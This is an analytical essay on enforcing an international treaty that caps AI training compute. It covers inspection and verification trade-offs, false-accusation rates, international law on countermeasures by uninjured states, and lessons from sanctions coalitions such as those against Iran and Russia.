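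Evidence about AI training would be harder to interpret than uranium enriched to 60 per cent. An article in War on the Rocks examines an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a set amount of computation. A large data centre's chips, buildings and power supply are visible, and its operator could keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. Chips might also use cryptography to certify how much computing they had done without showing what it was for.

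Observers outside a data centre can tell that it is busy, but not whether its computers are serving customers, running permitted research or training a forbidden model. To find out, inspectors might ask how the chips are connected, how heavily the operator uses them and what the training software does. From the answers, a rival would also learn how fast a state can gather computing power and which sites do military work. Even summary reports could reveal the pace of a company's experiments, and a government could store them until better AI systems could extract more from them.

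The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem in 1963, when they tried to ban all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and on-site inspections created opportunities for spying. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, but the United States wanted seven. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not ban underground tests.

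The article's proposed answer is "filterability". Inspection systems would separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state could check what the inspectors had collected and kept. War on the Rocks calls it conjecture whether this would work against a national government. Filtering also would not stop a developer from splitting a training run among several firms or countries, or prevent better algorithms from producing a dangerous model with a run below the limit.

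### Why most accusations could be false

If cheating is rare, even fairly good evidence can accuse more innocent states than guilty ones. Let r be the share of reviewed cases that are real breaches, d the probability that inspectors flag a real breach and f the probability that they flag an innocent case. The share of accusations that are false is

(1 − r)f / [(1 − r)f + rd].

Suppose inspectors use outside signs, such as power use, to flag 80 per cent of real breaches and 5 per cent of innocent cases. Among 1,000 cases with ten real breaches, they would flag eight breaches and about 50 innocent cases, so 86 per cent of the accusations would be false. They could demand stronger signs before accusing anyone, which might catch only half of the breaches but flag only 0.5 per cent of innocent cases. Or they could follow each alarm with an on-site inspection that confirms 90 per cent of the real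 breaches and clears 98 per cent of the innocent cases. These rates are invented, because no states have yet run such a system.

| Share of cases that are real breaches | False accusations, outside signs | False accusations, stronger signs | False accusations, signs then inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 4% | 1% |
| 5% | 54% | 16% | 3% |
| 1% | 86% | 50% | 12% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 91% | 58% |
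| Real breaches caught | 80% | 50% | 72% |

State A must be 75 per cent sure of a breach before it punishes. Relying on outside signs, it would punish only if at least about one case in six were a real breach. With inspections, one in 100 would be enough. A treaty that deters cheating well makes real breaches rarer, so it needs better evidence to keep its accusations believable. False penalties also weaken deterrence, as in Green and Porter's cartel model.

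Inspections improve the evidence, but each visit could expose secrets. In the group of 1,000 cases, inspectors would have to visit about 58 sites to confirm seven real breaches. If members allowed only the seven inspections that Washington wanted in 1963, most alarms would go unexamined. The calculation also assumes that the inspection's errors are independent of the first alarm's. They might not be, since an innocent military data centre could look suspicious from outside and its operators could then refuse to show inspectors enough to clear it.

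### One threshold or several steps

The standard of proof should depend on the harm that a mistake would do. Let q be the probability that the breach is real, W the harm from penalising an innocent state and M the harm from failing to act against a real violator. Acting does less expected harm than waiting when

q > W/(W + M).

In the example, joint punishment of a real violator is worth 70 units to the five members. Punishing an innocent state would cost them 30 and might cost that state another 40, so they should be at least 50 per cent sure of a violation before they punish. Pausing a suspicious training run for two weeks does much less harm. If an unnecessary pause costs 5 units and failing to pause a real breach costs 45, a 10 per cent chance of a breach is enough to justify a pause. Even if only one case in 100 were a real breach, 14 per cent of the alarms raised by outside signs would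 be correct, which is above that threshold.

A trigger with three steps seems better than a single threshold. An alarm leads to an inspection, the suspect training run pauses while inspectors work, and penalties begin only after they confirm a breach. A single threshold is simpler and gives the violator fewer decisions to contest. But if the only available response is severe, members have to choose between punishing on weak evidence and waiting while the run continues.

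Iran's case shows a risk in each design. Snapback could only restore all six resolutions together, which may be one reason the Europeans waited so long to use it, although they also hoped for a negotiated settlement. The earlier complaint step was milder, but after the Europeans began it in January 2020, the participants extended it without a deadline. The Europeans did not notify the Council until more than five years later.

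An AI treaty could set deadlines that neither the accused nor its friends can extend. The commission and Council stages for Iran take 45 days even without further delays, which is three quarters of a 60-day training run. OPCW inspectors can arrive within 12 hours of giving notice, and the inspected state has no right to refuse them. If an AI treaty adopted the same rule, inspectors might finish in ten days, and members might have four more days to respond to their report. If a state refused the inspectors or kept its run going, the other members could treat that as a breach and stop renewing its chip licences.

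Rivals might abuse these rules by demanding inspections to learn secrets or delay a competitor. The treaty could let any member ask for an inspection but leave inspectors to decide whether the signs justify a pause. It could also require a member that requested a pause on false evidence to pay for that pause.

Once inspectors confirm a breach, penalties should begin automatically unless members vote to stop them. Suppose a decision takes the votes of four of the five members. If penalties need approval, two friends of the violator can block them by abstaining, but if penalties begin automatically, the violator needs four friends to stop them. Each member would still have to close its own market to the violator, and members that the breach had not directly harmed might doubt that international law allowed them to.

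## Giving uninjured states a legal right to join in

A government that accepts the evidence of a breach can still claim that it has no legal right to respond. If the violator used a forbidden model to attack D's computer networks, for example, the other treaty members might say that only D may punish it, and for some penalties they could be right. Whether they are depends on the law of state responsibility, which governs what follows when a state breaks an international obligation. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out this law in 2001 in articles with a commentary. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of them as customary law, unwritten rules that states follow because they accept them as binding.

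### Penalties that need no permission

A state needs a legal justification only for a penalty that would otherwise break one of its own obligations. It may always recall its ambassador, end voluntary aid or stop exports it never promised. Lawyers call such unfriendly but lawful acts retorsion. A state that uses retorsion does not have to show that the breach injured it, or even that there was a breach.

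A countermeasure is a non-forcible act that would normally be unlawful but that the law permits in response to another state's breach. In 1978 France refused to let an American airline switch to a different-sized plane in London on its flights from the west coast of the United States. The United States responded by ordering a halt to Air France's flights to Los Angeles, which an aviation agreement entitled the airline to operate. An arbitration tribunal found that France had broken the agreement and accepted the American response as a lawful countermeasure.

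The table applies this distinction to some penalties that members of an AI treaty might use.

| Penalty | Obligation it might break | What the punishers need |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to sell chips | None, unless a trade agreement limits export bans | Nothing, or a security exception in the trade agreement |
| Excluding the violator from shared computing | The AI treaty, if it promises access | A clause in the AI treaty |
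| Keeping its deposit | The duty to return it | A clause in the AI treaty |
| A tariff on all its exports | Trade agreements | An exception in trade law |
| Stopping its airlines from landing | Aviation agreements | A right to take countermeasures |
| Freezing its central bank's assets | Possibly the immunity of state property | Lawyers disagree |

Many joint sanctions may need no special legal right. Jackson and Paddeu (2024), in *Countermeasures of Others*, note that at least some sanctions that states impose together do not breach the target's rights. They add that when a sanction seems to breach those rights, the state imposing it might not acknowledge this. A government that controls a stage of the chip supply chain and has no trade agreement with the violator therefore has a poor legal excuse for continuing to sell to it.

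### Which states count as injured

Article 42 defines which states count as injured. A state is injured if the violator owed the obligation to it individually, as a host government owes another country the protection of its embassy. A state is also injured if the violator owed the obligation to a whole group but the breach specially affected that state. If a country illegally pollutes the high seas, for example, the states whose beaches the pollution reaches are injured. An injured state can demand in its own right that the violator stop the breach and repair the harm, and it can take countermeasures if the violator refuses.

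Article 48 gives weaker rights to the other states in the group. They can demand that the breach stop, ask for assurances that it will not happen again, and claim reparation on behalf of the injured state. In the 1920s, four states sued Germany for refusing to let the steamship Wimbledon through the Kiel Canal. France won damages because a French company had borne the loss. Japan had no economic interest in the voyage and asked only for a declaration that Germany had broken its obligations. Nothing in Article 48 allows a state in Japan's position to take countermeasures.

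This difference could leave a violator unpunished even when one state is willing to act. In the invented example, A would punish alone but D would not. If only D is injured and the penalty requires a countermeasure, A may have no right to impose it. In that case, the group loses the 14 units that A's punishment would have brought.

### Why a breach of an AI treaty may injure every member

Members of an AI treaty might avoid this problem through Article 42(b)(ii). Under this provision, a breach injures every state in the group if it radically changes the position of all of them regarding further performance of the obligation. Each state may then respond individually, even if it has suffered no measurable damage. The Commission had in mind treaties in which each party keeps the rule only because the others do, such as a disarmament treaty. If a party to the Antarctic Treaty claimed sovereignty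 over an unclaimed part of Antarctica, the claim would injure all the other parties.

A limit on AI training resembles a disarmament treaty in this respect. A government with frontier developers holds them back because it expects rival governments to do the same, and a large secret training run by a rival removes that reason. If the limit qualifies as the same kind of obligation, A, B, C, D and E are all injured, and the dispute over uninjured states does not affect them.

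The violator could object that the Commission wanted the provision to be narrow, so a late report or a training run slightly above the limit would probably not injure everyone. It could also argue that a limit meant to protect humanity from accidents resembles a human rights treaty more than a disarmament treaty. A government that tortures its citizens wrongs them but does not make it harder for other governments to refrain from torture. If a court accepted this comparison, most members would have only the rights in Article 48. The violator might add that D has no frontier developers and so gave up nothing in return for the others' restraint. D could answer that, according to the commentary, a breach also injures states if it radically affects the enjoyment of their rights, and that D joined the treaty to be safe from forbidden systems.

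I expect a large and deliberate breach would qualify, but negotiators need not leave this to a court. They can write into the treaty that each party's restraint depends on the others' restraint, and list the breaches that injure every party.

The Commission modelled Article 42 on Article 60 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). Article 60 covers a different response, suspending or ending the treaty itself. It applies only to a material breach, such as the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. If the breach radically changes every party's position, any party other than the violator may suspend the treaty for itself. This would usually be a bad response to a breach of an AI treaty, because it would free the punishers to exceed the training limit too. A state must also normally give at least three months' notice before suspending a treaty,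 which is longer than a 60-day training run. The other parties can suspend the treaty for the violator alone, but only if they all agree, so one friend of the violator could prevent it. Article 60 does not override a treaty's own rules on breach, so negotiators can write better ones.

### What countermeasures cannot do

Under Article 49, even an injured state may take countermeasures only to make the violator comply, and under Article 53 it must end them once the violator has done so. This rules out some of the punishments that deter best in repeated games. A permanent sanction stops being a countermeasure once the violator complies, and so does a four-year exclusion if the shirker starts doing its share after one year. The treaty has to authorise such penalties unless they consist only of retorsion.

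But the other members can continue countermeasures after the violator finishes its training run, until it makes the reparation it owes. They might, for instance, demand that it delete the model.

Countermeasures are also limited to states that have broken an obligation. If C keeps trading with the violator and the treaty does not forbid this, C has done nothing unlawful, and the other members cannot take countermeasures against it. If the treaty required members to join in the punishment, C's failure to do so would be a breach, and the others could then take countermeasures against C. The law allows countermeasures to harm others incidentally. If a lawful suspension of a trade agreement bankrupts a company in C, C has no legal complaint unless the suspension broke an obligation to C.

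The penalty must be proportionate to the injury, given how serious the breach is and which rights are at stake. In a case about dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) ruled that Hungary had broken its treaty with Czechoslovakia by abandoning a joint project. It still found Czechoslovakia's response unlawful, because diverting the river deprived Hungary of its fair share of the water. Countermeasures may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights, and the states imposing them must still respect diplomats' immunity and any procedure for settling the dispute.

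Before taking countermeasures, an injured state has to call on the violator to comply, announce what it plans to do and offer to negotiate. It can do all this in quick succession, and it can take urgent steps first, such as freezing assets that the violator might move abroad. If the breach has stopped and a court with binding authority is considering the dispute, the injured state must suspend its countermeasures, unless the violator is obstructing the proceedings.

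A state that punishes the wrong country acts unlawfully, even if it made an honest mistake. A punishes only if it is more than 75 per cent sure of a breach, but that figure assumes that it loses only the 6 units it spends if it is wrong. If it also had to pay an innocent state 8 units in compensation, it would need to be more than 87.5 per cent sure. A finding by inspectors would help A reach that level of certainty. The treaty could also share the compensation among all members when a state had relied on such a finding in good faith.

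### The dispute over uninjured states

The Commission nearly gave uninjured states a right to take countermeasures. Its 2000 draft let them do so at an injured state's request, or on their own initiative after a serious breach of a duty owed to the whole international community. Several governments objected, and the Commission replaced the provision with the present Article 54, which preserves the right of uninjured states to take "lawful measures" without settling whether countermeasures are among them. The Commission described the practice at the time as embryonic. Dawidowicz recalls in *Third-party countermeasures* that James Crawford, who led the Commission's work on the articles, called the subject "extremely controversial".

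Inconsistent vocabulary adds to the confusion. Delerue, in *States' Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace*, calls countermeasures "third-party" when an uninjured state takes them because the violator owed the duty to a group of states or to all states, and "collective" when it takes them because the injured state asked for help. *Collective Countermeasures in Response to Cyber Operations under International Law* records almost the reverse distinction.

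In 1986, the ICJ considered countermeasures on another state's behalf in a case about the United States' use of force against Nicaragua. The United States accused Nicaragua of supporting armed groups in El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica. The Court held that such support could have justified countermeasures only by those three states. Delerue notes that the ruling leaves some room for argument, because the American measures included force and none of the three had asked for them. Crawford thought a request might have changed the result.

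Supporters of a wider right point to how states have acted. Dawidowicz (2017) finds in *Third-Party Countermeasures in State Practice* that by 2001 there were already far more cases than the few the Commission had identified, and that the number has grown since. The cases in his book *Third-Party Countermeasures in International Law* include the trade embargo on Argentina after it invaded the Falkland Islands, and the Arab states' flight ban, asset freeze and trade embargo against Syria.

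However, practice creates customary law only if states also believe that the law permits what they are doing. The article *Third-Party Countermeasures* argues that this belief is hard to find, and that the Commission was correct to leave the right out. Governments usually describe their sanctions as policy and avoid justifying them legally. For example, several European governments banned flights by Yugoslav airlines in 1998 because of the repression in Kosovo. Britain at first planned to give the year's notice that its aviation agreement with Yugoslavia required, but then stopped the flights at once, explaining that President Milošević had forfeited the right to notice "on moral and political grounds". Dawidowicz can count this as a case of third-party countermeasures, but the explanation is poor evidence that Britain thought it had a legal right to act.

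States have been more explicit about cyber operations. In 2019 Estonia's president called for uninjured states to be able to take countermeasures in support of a victim. France replied within months that "collective counter-measures are not authorised" (quoted in Schmitt and Watts 2021). Delerue found that 33 states had published positions on international law in cyberspace by June 2025, and that 11 of these discussed countermeasures by uninjured states. The table groups ten of the 11. The other, the United Kingdom, used wording that could fit several views.

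| Reason an uninjured state may act | Permitted now | Open to it | Not permitted now |
|---|---|---|---|
| The violator owed the duty to all states | Austria, Colombia, Costa Rica, Ireland, Poland | Denmark | None |
| The injured state asked for help | Costa Rica, Estonia, Ireland | New Zealand | Canada, France |

Costa Rica accepts both reasons and would allow responses that have nothing to do with computers. According to Chatham House, Ireland raises the case of a government that commits grave human rights violations without injuring another state. If only injured states could take countermeasures, no state could take them against that government.

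These statements would help members of an AI treaty less than the table suggests. Poland and Ireland emphasise peremptory norms, the few rules that no treaty can override, such as the ban on aggression. Austria and Colombia refer to duties owed to the international community as a whole. A new limit on AI training would bind only the states that accepted it, so a government could support third-party countermeasures against aggression and still reject them for breaches of that limit. The other 22 states said nothing on the question. They include China, whose representative argued in 2017 against introducing countermeasures into cyberspace at all.

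The ICJ has made it easier for uninjured states to bring legal claims. In 1966 it dismissed a case that Ethiopia and Liberia had brought over South Africa's rule in what is now Namibia, because it found that they had no legal interest of their own. Four years later it recognised that states owe some duties to the whole international community, including not to commit aggression or genocide. In 2022 it allowed The Gambia to pursue a genocide case against Myanmar, although the alleged crimes had not specially affected The Gambia. In a 2025 advisory opinion, it treated states' duties to protect the climate as owed to all. However, neither the 2022 ruling nor the 2025 opinion established that uninjured states may also take countermeasures.

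Dias (2024) concludes that there is still too little evidence of such a right, although support has grown since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. This seems the safest reading for a treaty designer. A state can make a respectable legal case either for punishing or for staying out, depending on which it wants to do.

### The Russian central bank's money

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the European Union, the United States and several allies froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's assets. Ukraine is an injured state and could take countermeasures against Russia, but most of the money is in countries that Russia did not attack. A similar problem would arise if a violator injured D while Taiwan or the Netherlands controlled the only penalty that could hurt the violator.

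The freeze is the easier part to defend. Some lawyers think it breaches no Russian right and is therefore retorsion, while others justify it as a third-party countermeasure to Russia's violation of the ban on aggression. The governments could also return the money later.

Giving the money to Ukraine is harder to justify. Delerue cites Hathaway, Mills and Poston, who argue that uninjured states may take countermeasures to compel Russia to pay reparations. A legal opinion prepared for the EU also supports third-party countermeasures and calls the opposing view "rigid". The main objection is that countermeasures are supposed to be temporary and reversible "as far as possible", and money Ukraine has spent on rebuilding cannot easily be returned. Supporters can reply that this wording does not require full reversibility, and that the payment would reduce the reparations Russia already owes. But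 deducting the payment from Russia's debt would settle part of it without Russia's consent, which goes further than pressing Russia to pay.

The ban on aggression is among the duties most clearly owed to all states, yet lawyers still disagree about what uninjured states may do when Russia breaks it. Members of an AI treaty would therefore be unwise to rely on the argument that uninjured states may punish a secret training run because it breaches a duty owed to all. A deposit avoids the problem because the violator agreed, when it joined, that it could lose the money.

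### The risk of abuse by strong states

The strongest objection to a wider right is that powerful states would use it most. A country with a large economy can freeze a small country's assets in the name of the common interest, and the small country can do little in return. The Commission warned that countermeasures are open to abuse and that inequality between states makes this worse.

Supporters also point out that some states are less able than others to respond to cyber operations. Strasberg and Gherezghiher (2025) see this inequality as the attraction of letting other states act for an injured one, and New Zealand makes a similar point about victims that are weaker than their attackers. If only the injured state may respond, a strong violator has little to fear from breaking its obligations to a weak one, as Antigua found in its gambling dispute with the United States.

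Both arguments have force, so the best answer is to give uninjured states a right to join in, with conditions. Prusskaya (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Third-Party Countermeasures Under the Law of State Responsibility*, says economic countermeasures must be proportional, necessary and temporary. An AI treaty could also require inspectors to confirm the breach first and, if one state has suffered most of the harm, require the others to consult it.

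Joint action also needs a limit on the total penalty. If a breach does 100 units of harm and five states each impose a loss of 100, each may think its own response proportionate, but the violator loses 500. The Commission's 2000 draft would have required states acting together to cooperate to keep their countermeasures within the law. Treaty members could do this by capping the combined penalty and dividing it among themselves, which would also show each member how much the others expected it to do.

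### What a treaty can authorise

Negotiators can settle most of these disputes in advance, because special rules that states agree on take precedence over the Commission's articles. The treaty could state that a confirmed breach of the training limit injures every party, and it could list the responses that each party may use. It could also bar the violator from retaliating against members that use them. These rights should continue to apply after the violator withdraws from the treaty. Otherwise, the violator could start a forbidden training run, leave, and claim that the penalties no longer applied.

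Negotiators should be careful about copying the WTO's system, in which a state needs authorisation before it retaliates. A similar clause could stop members from responding until a tribunal had ruled, by which time the training run might be over. It would be safer to let members act on the inspectors' finding and let the accused state challenge them afterwards.

Negotiators would still have to choose between giving states a right to punish and giving them a duty to do so. A right protects willing punishers from legal claims but leaves other states free to do nothing. A duty would expose states that failed to punish to compensation claims and countermeasures, but it might keep some states out of the treaty. Negotiators could compromise by requiring responses that place little burden on the punishing state, such as refusing to renew the violator's chip licences, and leaving more burdensome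 ones optional.

A treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it, so a non-party that trains a forbidden model has not broken the limit. Members can still refuse to sell it chips if they have no duty to sell them, or sell chips only under contracts that let them withhold the licence. But they cannot use the AI treaty to cancel a non-party's rights under trade or aviation agreements. Only the UN Security Council could impose the limit on nearly every state, and any of its five permanent members could veto that.

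A legal right to punish removes an excuse for not punishing, but states still bear the cost. Even if all five members in the example had the right, only A would use it unasked. Removing the excuse does strengthen the threat against shirkers. When members excuse half of the shirkers they notice because the evidence is doubtful, D's deposit has to exceed 16 units. If they also excused half of the rest because the law was doubtful, it would have to exceed 32. A clear clause would bring it back to 16.

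## Keeping a sanctions coalition together

A clear right to punish lets treaty members join sanctions, but it does not stop them from dropping out later. Sanctions can last for years, during which exporters lose customers, elections bring in new governments, and the violator offers good terms to anyone willing to trade. Backsliding is a government's gradual abandonment of sanctions it had agreed to apply. A backslider does its share at first, so the other members and the violator have to guess how long it will keep doing so.

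### How a leading state finds partners

One state usually organises the sanctions, and the others would rather leave the work to it. Martin (1992), in *Coercive cooperation*, used game theory, 99 cases since 1945 and four case studies to examine how the leading state wins partners. Her models contain three routes to joint sanctions, according to Walentek, in *Instrumental or Symbolic?*. In coincidence, two states each want sanctions for their own reasons. In coadjustment, both gain if both act, but each would rather leave it to the other, as B and C would in the invented example. In coercion, a powerful state pushes reluctant partners into joining. State A could try this, since it punishes without being asked and wants others to join.

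The leading state can threaten its partners or offer to pay them, but either works only if they believe it. *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions* (Martin 1993) argues that a leader is more believable when backing down would embarrass it. A government would lose face by breaking its word if it had accepted heavy losses from its own sanctions or taken the dispute to an international organisation. In Martin's data, more expensive sanctions are associated with more cooperation, and the involvement of international institutions also matters.

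This complicates the case for penalties that put little burden on the states imposing them. If a penalty barely burdens A, B has little proof that A will persist, although B also has less reason to stay out. The best arrangement would put a visible burden on A and a light one on everyone else. For instance, A could pay a large deposit that it would forfeit if it were the first to abandon the sanctions.

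In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to make its NATO allies join sanctions against the Soviet Union over martial law in Poland by threatening them with a trade war. American firms lobbied against the sanctions, and members of Congress introduced bills to end them. Martin takes this as a sign that Congress would not have supported a trade war, so the allies had good reason to doubt the threat.

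The gravity of the offence may instead explain the link between cost and cooperation, since a grave offence could make the leader accept heavy losses and also make its partners more willing to help. Martin notes that states may sometimes impose no sanctions because each hopes another will take the lead. A data set of sanctions leaves out these cases, which are the worst failures of second-order cooperation.

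### Why ad hoc coalitions did worse

Partners are useful only if they make the sanctions more effective. Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, examined 110 observations from between 1914 and 1990. The leading state had no cooperation from others in 61 of them and significant cooperation in only ten (9.1 per cent). Those ten coalitions accounted for an average of 56 per cent of the sanctioned state's trade, compared with 18 per cent for states acting alone. Yet earlier studies had found either no link between cooperation and success or a negative one.

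Drezner's data did not support two possible explanations for why cooperation might look useless. The first is that leaders seek partners mainly in the hardest disputes, but he found no significant link between cooperation and territorial disputes or hostile relations. The second is that a coalition united by a principle cannot compromise. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, for example, it offered to leave all but two islands, and the coalition had to refuse because it had formed to defend Kuwait's sovereignty. In Drezner's data, however, appeals to sovereignty did not make sanctions last longer.

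Drezner then tested the remaining explanation, enforcement. He scored the target's concessions from 0 to 4 and cooperation from 1 to 4, and recorded whether an international organisation had called for or enforced the sanctions. Without an organisation's support, each one-point increase in cooperation lowered the predicted concession score by 0.594. With support, it raised the score by 0.321, a difference of 0.915. Both the 0.594 decrease and the 0.915 difference are statistically significant. The table combines these two estimates with the separate estimate for an organisation's support, −1.396, to compare each kind of coalition with a state acting alone and without support.

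| Cooperation | Without an organisation | With an organisation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.48 |
| Minor | −0.59 | −0.16 |
| Modest | −1.19 | +0.16 |
| Significant | −1.78 | +0.48 |

These numbers are on the statistical model's underlying scale, not the concession score. Raising the target's losses by 1 per cent of its national product adds 0.21 on that scale. Ad hoc coalitions with significant cooperation imposed average losses of 3.27 per cent, compared with 1.04 per cent for unsupported states acting alone, so the extra pressure adds about 0.46. That is much less than the 1.78 that the coalition loses.

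The right-hand column is less reliable because the −1.396 could easily be due to chance and only 24 episodes had an organisation's support. When Drezner measured success against the leader's stated demand instead of the size of the concession, the benefit of support narrowly missed statistical significance. The evidence that ad hoc coalitions did worse than lone states is therefore stronger than the evidence that supported coalitions did better than lone states.

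Drezner blames backsliding for the poor record of ad hoc coalitions. The American grain embargo after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan shows how backsliding can spread. Eight days after President Carter announced the embargo, Canada, Australia, Argentina and the European Community promised not to exploit it. Within days the Soviet Union offered Argentina 25 per cent above the market price, and Argentina withdrew. Australia and Canada then increased their sales too. The Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes of grain in 1980, and President Reagan lifted the embargo three months after taking office.

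The same could happen among the five treaty members if each punishes only while it gains from the joint effort. When all five punish, D gains 10 and gives up 6. If B and C leave, the remaining three raise the probability that the violator stops by 0.6, which is worth only 6 to D. D and E then have no reason to continue, and A is again the only one punishing. A violator that expects this will wait instead of conceding.

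Drezner infers backsliding from the pattern of results and did not count the states that deserted. The target's losses rose with cooperation whether or not an organisation was involved, so secret trade does not seem to explain the failures. But organisations may choose to support sanctions that their members would have kept up anyway, in which case their support would partly reflect the coalition's strength rather than cause it.

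### What an organisation can add

Drezner doubts that threats to punish deserters are credible, because the remaining members may later prefer to drop them. He thinks organisations help mainly in other ways. They can pass money to wavering members, as happened with Jordan and Turkey during the sanctions on Iraq. Regular meetings let each government see that the others are holding firm. A government can also tell angry exporters that it must honour the organisation's decision. In 1993 and 1994 Japan was reluctant to impose sanctions on North Korea without the United Nations, partly because Japanese parties had embarrassing financial links with an association of Korean residents. UN backing would have made it easier for Japan to act despite those links.

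Repeated dealings can help even without an organisation. Suppose each of two states gains b when the other punishes and loses c, after counting its own benefit, when it punishes itself. If they will meet again with probability w, and each stops once the other has stopped, cooperation pays when

(b − c)/(1 − w) ≥ b, or w ≥ c/b.

For B and C, b is 4 and c is 2, so a 50 per cent chance of another joint case is enough. For D and E, b is 2 and c is 4, so no probability is high enough for the two small states to sustain a bargain. In another of Walentek's models, a state that has never dealt with its partner relies on the partner's reputation, and the probability of knowing that reputation replaces w. His statistical results suggest that states that kept up earlier sanctions find partners more easily. Long membership of international organisations seems to matter mostly for leaders with a poor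 record.

Newer data also cast doubt on the idea that partners are a handicap. Walentek reports that Bapat and Morgan studied 888 threatened or imposed sanctions and found joint sanctions more effective on average than those of a single state, and that an update to 1,412 cases gave the same result. In their analysis, joint sanctions did well when they concerned a single issue, but needed an organisation to succeed when they concerned several. Drezner's warning about ad hoc coalitions may therefore depend on his smaller sample. An AI coalition could reduce the risk of failure by keeping to one issue and demanding only that the violator end the forbidden training run and delete the model.

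An organisation's support may also protect punishers from retaliation. In *Sanctions, Countersanctions, and Power*, Mertens examined whether targets imposed their own sanctions within a year, using cases that began between 1945 and 2005. The table gives the predicted risk of retaliation.

| Size of the sanctioning states' economy | Without an organisation | With an organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Over 100 times the target's | 1.0% | 1.3% |
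| Less than a third of the target's | 12.2% | 1.7% |

Support makes retaliation look less legitimate and gives the target reason to expect that other members of the organisation might join in if it escalates. If retaliation would reduce A's payoff by 20 units, a 12.2 per cent risk of it lowers A's expected gain by 2.4, more than the 2 A gains by punishing alone. A 1.7 per cent risk lowers it by only 0.3. The estimate is limited because Mertens counts any sanctions the target imposed within the year, whatever their motive, and found only 73 such cases in the main sample.

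### When outsiders replace the lost trade

A coalition can hold together and still fail if other states sell the violator what it needs. This is called sanctions busting, and it differs from backsliding because the states responsible may never have promised to take part. In the invented example, if outsiders replace a share s of the trade that each punisher cuts off, each punishment raises the probability that the violator stops by only 0.2 × (1 − s). A would no longer punish alone once s reaches 25 per cent. If all five punish, D and E no longer gain enough to cover their costs once s reaches 40 per cent, although the group would still gain 30.

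Wei (2023), in *Strategic Third-Party Actors in Economic Sanctions*, argues that a government is less likely to impose sanctions if it expects a third state to undermine them for geopolitical reasons. The third state watches whether the leader is willing to punish busting. The sanctions that governments impose may therefore face less busting than the ones they considered and dropped would have faced, which could be one reason Drezner found that busting had so little effect.

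Adding the third state to the coalition is the obvious solution, but a new partner brings its own demands. Wei finds that leaders are more willing to form coalitions with states that add a lot of pressure, and less willing when the partner's foreign policy differs greatly from theirs. Such differences may make the states best able to replace lost trade the hardest to recruit.

### The sanctions on Russia

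The sanctions that followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 raised these problems together. The United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Switzerland took part. They could not use the Security Council, where Russia has a veto, but the EU gave 27 of the participating governments a common procedure, and the G7 helped the largest economies coordinate.

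Members protected their own industries from the beginning. Wei notes early exemptions for Russian diamonds going to Belgium, uranium going to France and Italian luxury goods going to Russia. Germany rejected an oil embargo in April 2022 and dropped its opposition a month later. Large economies outside the coalition bought what its members gave up. Russia supplied about 2 per cent of India's imported oil before the invasion and more than a third in 2023. Trade between China and Russia grew from about $147 billion in 2021 to about $240 billion in 2023. Turkey, a NATO member, also refused to join and expanded its trade with Russia. By some measures the Russian economy shrank by only 2.1 per cent in 2022, far less than many had expected.

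The United States responded with secondary sanctions, which penalise foreign firms or states for dealing with the target. In December 2023 it threatened to cut off foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's war industries. Many banks in China, Turkey and the Gulf then refused or delayed Russian payments, because access to dollars was worth far more to them than their Russian business. Chinese exports to Russia in March 2024 were about 16 per cent lower than a year earlier. The threat made trade slower and more expensive, but traders found smaller banks and intermediaries to handle payments, and exports for the whole of 2024 were slightly higher than in 2023.

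Washington also punished selectively. In August 2025 it put an extra 25 per cent tariff on Indian goods because India bought Russian oil, but it imposed no such tariff on China, which bought more and could retaliate harder. Governments sometimes waive secondary sanctions too. Wei cites the Biden administration's decision to spare the Russian-owned company behind the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline, and suggests that waivers may show other states that the leader is unwilling to enforce its own rules.

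A single EU government could endanger the whole effort, because the main economic sanctions expire every six months unless all members agree to renew them. If, for illustration, each renewal had a 5 per cent chance of failing, the sanctions would have only about a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten renewals. Under the snapback rule for Iran, by contrast, one permanent member of the Security Council could bring penalties back.

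Reluctant members mostly used their veto power to bargain. When the EU adopted its embargo on Russian oil in 2022, Hungary obtained an exemption for oil delivered by pipeline. In January 2025, it delayed a renewal of sanctions until it received assurances about its energy supplies. Slovakia held up a new set of sanctions that summer over the planned end of Russian gas imports. Every renewal up to early 2026 still passed, which is better than the record of ad hoc coalitions would suggest.

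The other members eventually found ways to pass some measures that a single member could not veto. In December 2025 they used the EU's emergency economic powers, which need only a qualified majority, to keep the Russian central bank's money frozen without having to renew the freeze every six months. In January 2026 they adopted a phased ban on Russian gas as an ordinary EU law, over the objections of Hungary and Slovakia. Most other sanctions still needed unanimous renewal.

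The Russian case supports the view that organisations reduce backsliding, but it also shows that reducing backsliding may achieve little when large economies stay outside the coalition. An AI coalition would have less trouble with outsiders if it controlled a chokepoint they could not replace. Penalties that begin unless members vote to stop them should also continue unless members vote to end them.

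### Paying members to take part

Exemptions can keep a reluctant member in the coalition, but they weaken the punishment. Suppose D may keep half of its trade with the violator. D then loses 3 units by punishing instead of 6, and its punishment raises the probability that the violator stops by 0.1 instead of 0.2. D would still be 2 units better off shirking, and the group would lose 10 units of benefit to spare D a loss of 3. A side payment, meaning money or another benefit that one member gives another for its cooperation, keeps the punishment at full strength.

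The table shows the smallest payments that would make up for what each state gives up by punishing instead of shirking.

| Member | Net gain if it alone shirks | Net gain if all punish, unpaid | Payment | Net gain after payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32 | 34 | Pays 12 | 22 |
| B and C, each | 16 | 14 | Receives 2 | 16 |
| D and E, each | 8 | 4 | Receives 4 | 8 |

A is left with 22, compared with 2 if it punishes alone, so it could add a little to each payment to make punishing strictly better than shirking. The payments move money between members without changing the group's total gain of 70. They also avoid the need to punish shirkers, provided A can see which members are doing their share.

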